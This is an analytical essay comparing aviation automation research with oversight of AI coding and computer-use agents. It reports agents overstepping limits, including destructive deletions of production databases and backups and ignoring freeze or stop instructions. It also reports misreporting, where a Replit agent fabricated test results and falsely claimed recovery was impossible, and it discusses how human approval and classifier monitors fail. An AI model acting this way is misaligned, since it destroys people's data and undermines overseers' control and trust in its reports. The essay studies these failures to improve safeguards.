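Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of harm and controversy involving AI, checked 950 candidates against the linked reports, and analysed 695 incidents. They sorted the failures into twelve types, such as a user being unable to see what the agent was doing or to stop it. They also recorded how much the system did on its own. A person was involved at each step in 453 incidents, and the system took the lead in the other 242.

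All twelve types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. A user can disregard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have changed files or affected someone else by the time the user sees its mistake. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the system was working with high autonomy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has configured the agent as well as on the model. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An agent that could only report would have given him a list instead.

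The conclusion is plausible, but the incidents cannot fully establish it. No two incidents involve the same model and task under different configurations, a comparison Wang and colleagues propose for future work. The highly autonomous systems are also mostly newer. Public incidents overrepresent severe cases, and the counts are not estimates of how often each type occurs in use.

### Replit and Kiro

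In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live production database, even though the founder using the agent had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control*, add that the agent had earlier fabricated data and test results and wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

The founder had set the "freeze" by typing instructions, which the agent could fail to follow, and nothing outside the agent enforced them. The word suggests a mode in which the software cannot make changes. If he thought the database was locked, he was confused about the state of the system, much like a pilot who wrongly thinks the autothrottle is holding the speed. If he knew the freeze was only an instruction and expected the agent to obey it, his mistake was about the agent's reliability. It is unclear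 from the published summaries which he believed.

The Replit agent's false report about recovery has no close parallel in the cockpit accidents, because it misstated the consequences of the agent's own action. The altimeter at Amsterdam gave only a false height. A user who believed the agent's report would have had no reason to try to restore the data.

In the other case, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, assigned a bug to the company's Kiro coding agent in December 2025. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval that production changes normally needed. It deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues take this account from a repository that summarises press reports, not from a technical report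 by Amazon.

The same request from an engineer with ordinary access would presumably have stopped at the second approval. The agent's effective permissions therefore depended on whose account it was using, and a permission mode doesn't show whose account that is. Even if the agent decided badly, the access rules are part of the explanation, because they would also have let a careless engineer through. But an engineer who asks for a bug fix probably isn't thinking about every right attached to the account.

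Credentials can be misleading in the same way. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging system, a copy used for testing, when it used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete production data, and the agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read a warning and intervened in that time, so only a safeguard already in place could have helped.

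In these three cases, the person's understanding of the agent's authority was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. Calling all of them mode confusion would stretch the term, since only a typed freeze resembles a mode. But they support the broader lesson from the cockpit that an operator needs to know what the automation can do at a given moment.

### How carefully people review

The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users start the agent with a flag that disables the requests.

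This seems to be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have either used that bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control the computer.

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because if 99 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently examine some requests more closely than others. But plans give them more to disagree with, and users may reject many of them because they want a different approach, not because they caught a mistake.

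Anthropic tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When the researchers gave the same commands to the classifier, it blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
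| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The company published the totals and the two cases of disagreement, and the other two cells are calculated from those. If testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after more than 50 requests.

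The experiment is strong evidence that approval requests fail as the only safeguard, at least for people in the testers' position. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, which limits what we can conclude about the classifier but not about the testers, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

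Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own modes, so people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it over time. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging every step, and the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than she can review them. As she gets less practice at the underlying work, she becomes less able to spot errors. This is a version of the old worry that pilots who rely on automation lose their flying skills. The link to agents is still partly a prediction, since much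 of the paper's evidence comes from other forms of automation, self-reports and studies of chatbots.

### When an agent does what it was told

In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students who were new to agents use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it, using a test account, without showing it to the student first. All twenty students objected. They rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 out of 5 on this task, compared with 2.85 or less on the others.

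In another task, the agent planned a two-day schedule and saved it as a file without telling the students, which surprised eight of them. This was a small automation surprise, and the students discovered it as pilots often do, from the result rather than from any message.

The email is harder to classify. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did, and may think it did the task well, but wishes it had waited for explicit approval. They distinguish this from automation surprise, in which the user is confused about what happened.

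The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A clearer display of past actions would have helped the eight students with the unexpected file, but not the students whose email had already been sent. However, regret may be less separate from quality than the study suggests. The email task also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 out of 5 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some students may have wanted a review because they thought the email could have been better.

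The students asked for the safeguard that Anthropic's testers often failed to use. People may read a single email to their professor carefully but stop reading after dozens of requests to run commands, which would explain both results. If so, agents should ask rarely and show users something they can judge. Neither study compared the two kinds of request, so this is a guess.

### Wrong, strong and silent

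Dekker and Woods describe the hazard in general terms in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). A system may be unable to tell whether its model of the world matches its actual situation, and so take actions that suit the model but may do harm. According to Woods, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of such "literal-minded" machines in 1950. Dekker and Woods think the risk is greater now because organisations can deploy increasingly autonomous systems.

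"Strong" refers to the authority people have delegated to the system, and "silent" to how little it shows them about what it is doing. The Amsterdam autothrottle fits all three words. It acted as though the aircraft were about to touch down, it controlled the thrust, and its one-word label could also mean an ordinary descent. The PocketOS deletion fits "strong" very well, because the token gave the agent far more power than the task needed.

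"Silent" describes agents less well than autopilots. An autopilot displays a few words, whereas an agent can produce pages of reasoning, plans and explanations. The supervisor may have too much information rather than too little, and some of it may be false, as with Replit. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The supervisor can still find it as hard to learn what the agent will do next as a pilot does with an autopilot, but adding more messages would not help.

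Woods presented five proposals for agents in 2025. The first was to re-analyse accidents by starting from what the automation did, as Rayo and colleagues have done for aviation. The others concern design and testing:

- Support people in managing the configuration of several agents as the situation changes. Woods thinks this currently asks a great deal of people and gives them minimal support.
- Draw "What's Next" diagrams that look ahead to what each agent will do, given everything else that is going on.
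- Keep capacity in reserve, so that people and agents can adapt before they are overloaded.
- Test how well people and agents coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and how well they resume afterwards.

The diagrams address the question pilots asked about their automation, "What will it do next?" Woods has examples made for particular cases but acknowledges that no tools exist for producing them at scale. An autopilot's next step follows from known rules, whereas an agent often picks its next step only after seeing the result of the last one. A diagram could therefore show an agent's plan, but not reliably what it will do.

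He also points out that people need to see more when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews most commands instead of the user, but she still has to judge whether it does so adequately.

### Which cockpit advice carries over

The easiest advice to apply is to show the operator the current mode. An agent's permission modes follow fixed rules, so an analyst could check them with the state-machine methods used on autopilots. But a supervisor learns less from an agent's mode than a pilot learns from an aircraft's, because "auto mode on" mostly describes who checks the agent's actions, whereas "altitude hold" describes what the aircraft will do.

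Within a mode, the agent can choose among more actions than anyone could list. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A state machine with a "publish the report elsewhere" transition would have revealed the danger, but no analyst would have thought to include every such transition.

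That makes it more important to show the next action. Fifteen of the twenty students asked for better previews, and pilots asked for much the same from their automation. But these requests don't show that previews reduce errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, so a preview of the whole plan could even make people less watchful. A preview of the exact email about to go out avoids that problem, because the user approves the email itself.

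Cockpit research also suggests that automation should announce changes of authority. This principle needs some adapting for systems that take instructions in ordinary language, because people can easily mistake an instruction for a setting. A user who types "don't change anything" needs to know whether the software enforces it. Anthropic's advice to use deny rules is sound, but it relies on the user to know the difference between an instruction and an enforced rule. The announcement should also cover authority the agent inherits, such as the account it is acting under and what that account can delete.

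Updates change an AI agent's rules more often than they change those of aircraft automation. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or modifying files, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described how developers could enable the new mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, and Anthropic later extended this to all plans. In the terminal, a notice appears once, at the top of the first such session, whereas an airline would train its pilots on a change of this size. Someone who returns after a few months and misses the notice may expect the agent to ask when it won't.

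The advice not to rely on approval alone has the strongest support, because researchers have tested it on both pilots and users of agents. Pilots often approved clearances that contained a conflict, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Wang and colleagues list other ways an approval step can fail: the agent may skip it, the step may not cover the one operation that matters, or the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve its actions, as with Kiro.

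Some of the safeguards that should supplement approval are familiar from computer security. Yan and colleagues describe permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence. A sandbox, an isolated area in which the agent works, limits the damage from a bad command even if the user approves it. People can also make much of an agent's work reversible, an advantage that pilots don't have. But someone has to set this up beforehand, and the PocketOS backups didn't help because the agent could delete them too.

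Yan and colleagues also ask when a supervisor should take back control. Using archived records of agents at work, they predicted later errors better when they took recent ones into account, which suggests looking more closely after a mistake. The analysis was exploratory, and the test portion of one dataset had only 52 incidents. They tested their model of when to intervene only in simulations.

Advice that depends on training applies least well to AI agents, because most people who use them get nothing like an airline pilot's training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and preserve their skills. This might work in a company, but not for someone using an agent at home.

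Expertise in AI is not enough either. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment research at Meta who watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. She knew what the agent was doing and that it was wrong, but she had no working way to stop it from her phone.

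Untrained users therefore depend more on the system's design. The evidence supports limits that the software enforces and a stop command that works, but it is weaker for explanations. Woods cites a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people depending on the difficulty of the problem, and the AI's explanations did not improve how well the people and the AI performed together.

### Agents in military command

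Armed forces have begun to acquire AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced "Agent Network", which is meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods could support such a promise.

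They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. The assumptions fall into four groups:

| Assumption about the system | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can specify what it may encounter and do | It chooses its own sources and tools while it is running |
| It stays the same after testing | It accumulates memory, so it may behave differently a week later |
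| Tests of the parts are informative about the whole | Agents working together can behave in ways that none does alone |
| A person can supervise it | It is hard to understand, changes over time and passes work to other agents, leaving less time to step in |

The standby arrangement behind the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 shows why changes after testing matter. A similar change to a system of agents could happen without anyone deciding on it, for example if an agent started using a new tool or another agent joined after certification.

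Having AI agents present options to a commander instead of firing automatically may be less safe than it sounds, because the commander may also depend on the agents for the picture of the situation. The Patriot operators similarly depended on a computer's label when they approved a shot. If the agents have misidentified an aircraft, every option may rest on that mistake. Richard and colleagues therefore warn that an operator's presence does not prove there is human oversight.

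They analyze methods and don't report how Agent Network or any other fielded system has performed. They think testers could still justify narrower claims, such as that a system stays within a defined mission or that software enforces a particular limit. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service, and earlier results would have to expire at a fixed point.

They did not assess the assumption about supervision. That would require studies of human operators, which were outside the testing practices they reviewed, and a system stable enough for operators to learn how much to rely on it. The airline studies had such a system in the 737-300, whose autothrottle followed the same rules for every pilot, including those who answered the aborted-takeoff question incorrectly. An agent that accumulates memory might behave differently for two commanders, or for the same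 commander a month later.
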